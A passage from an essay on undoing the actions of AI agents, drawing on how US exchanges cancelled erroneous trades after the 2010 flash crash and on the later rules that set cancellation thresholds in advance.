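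Few systems offer any of this. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks and reports that rollback is the rarest capability. Some of those works are benchmarks and memory studies that don't need rollback, so rollback may be more common among systems that act on the outside world. The survey also isn't meant to be exhaustive. Even so, research has focused much more on helping agents store and find information than on helping them undo what they did with it.

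### Cancelling trades between strangers

A firm can usually decide for itself how to roll back its database, but a rollback is harder when it takes something away from people who did nothing wrong. US exchanges faced this problem after the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when they had to decide which of the day's strange trades to cancel.

They cancelled the roughly 20,000 trades made at prices more than 60% away from a reference price, generally the last one before the worst of the disruption, and let the rest stand. For a share with a reference price of $40, sales below $16 were cancelled. An investor who had sold at $15 got the shares back, while one who had sold at $16.50 lost $23.50 a share against the reference price and got nothing back.

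Cancellation could also hurt people who had helped steady the market. Suppose a trading firm bought 1,000 of those shares at $15 and sold them a few minutes later at $38, for a profit of $23,000. The exchange cancels the purchase but not the sale. The firm then owes 1,000 shares that it doesn't have, and if it buys them at $40, it loses $2,000.

A firm that expects this may stop buying when prices fall sharply, which is when the market most needs buyers. SEC and CFTC staff reported that uncertainty about which trades would be cancelled could affect traders' strategies and willingness to trade. Many of the traders they interviewed complained about how opaque the process had been and about the 60% line, which nobody could have planned for because the exchanges chose it after the trades took place.

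In September 2010 the SEC approved rules that set the lines in advance:

| Situation | The exchanges cancel trades that are off by at least |
|---|---|
| Trading in the share has paused; price up to $25 | 10% from the price that triggered the pause |
| Trading has paused; price above $25 and up to $50 | 5% |
| Trading has paused; price above $50 | 3% |
| No pause; 5 to 20 shares affected | 10% from the reference price |
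| No pause; more than 20 shares affected | 30% from the reference price |

Under the last of these rules, the investor who sold at $16.50 would have got the shares back. More importantly, a buyer could work out during a crash which purchases would stand. For example, with a reference price of $40 and more than 20 stocks affected, any purchase above $28 would stand.

Limit up-limit down price bands later reduced the need to cancel trades by preventing most bad trades. In 2022 the exchanges made their rules on erroneous trades permanent and stopped reviewing most trades during regular hours in shares that the bands cover.

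A business that lets an agent set prices or accept orders can also publish its rule in advance. The hotel could state in its booking terms that it may cancel a booking within 24 hours, with a full refund, if the price was less than half the normal rate. A customer who finds a room for $18 would then know to wait a day before buying a flight. Local consumer law may limit such a term.
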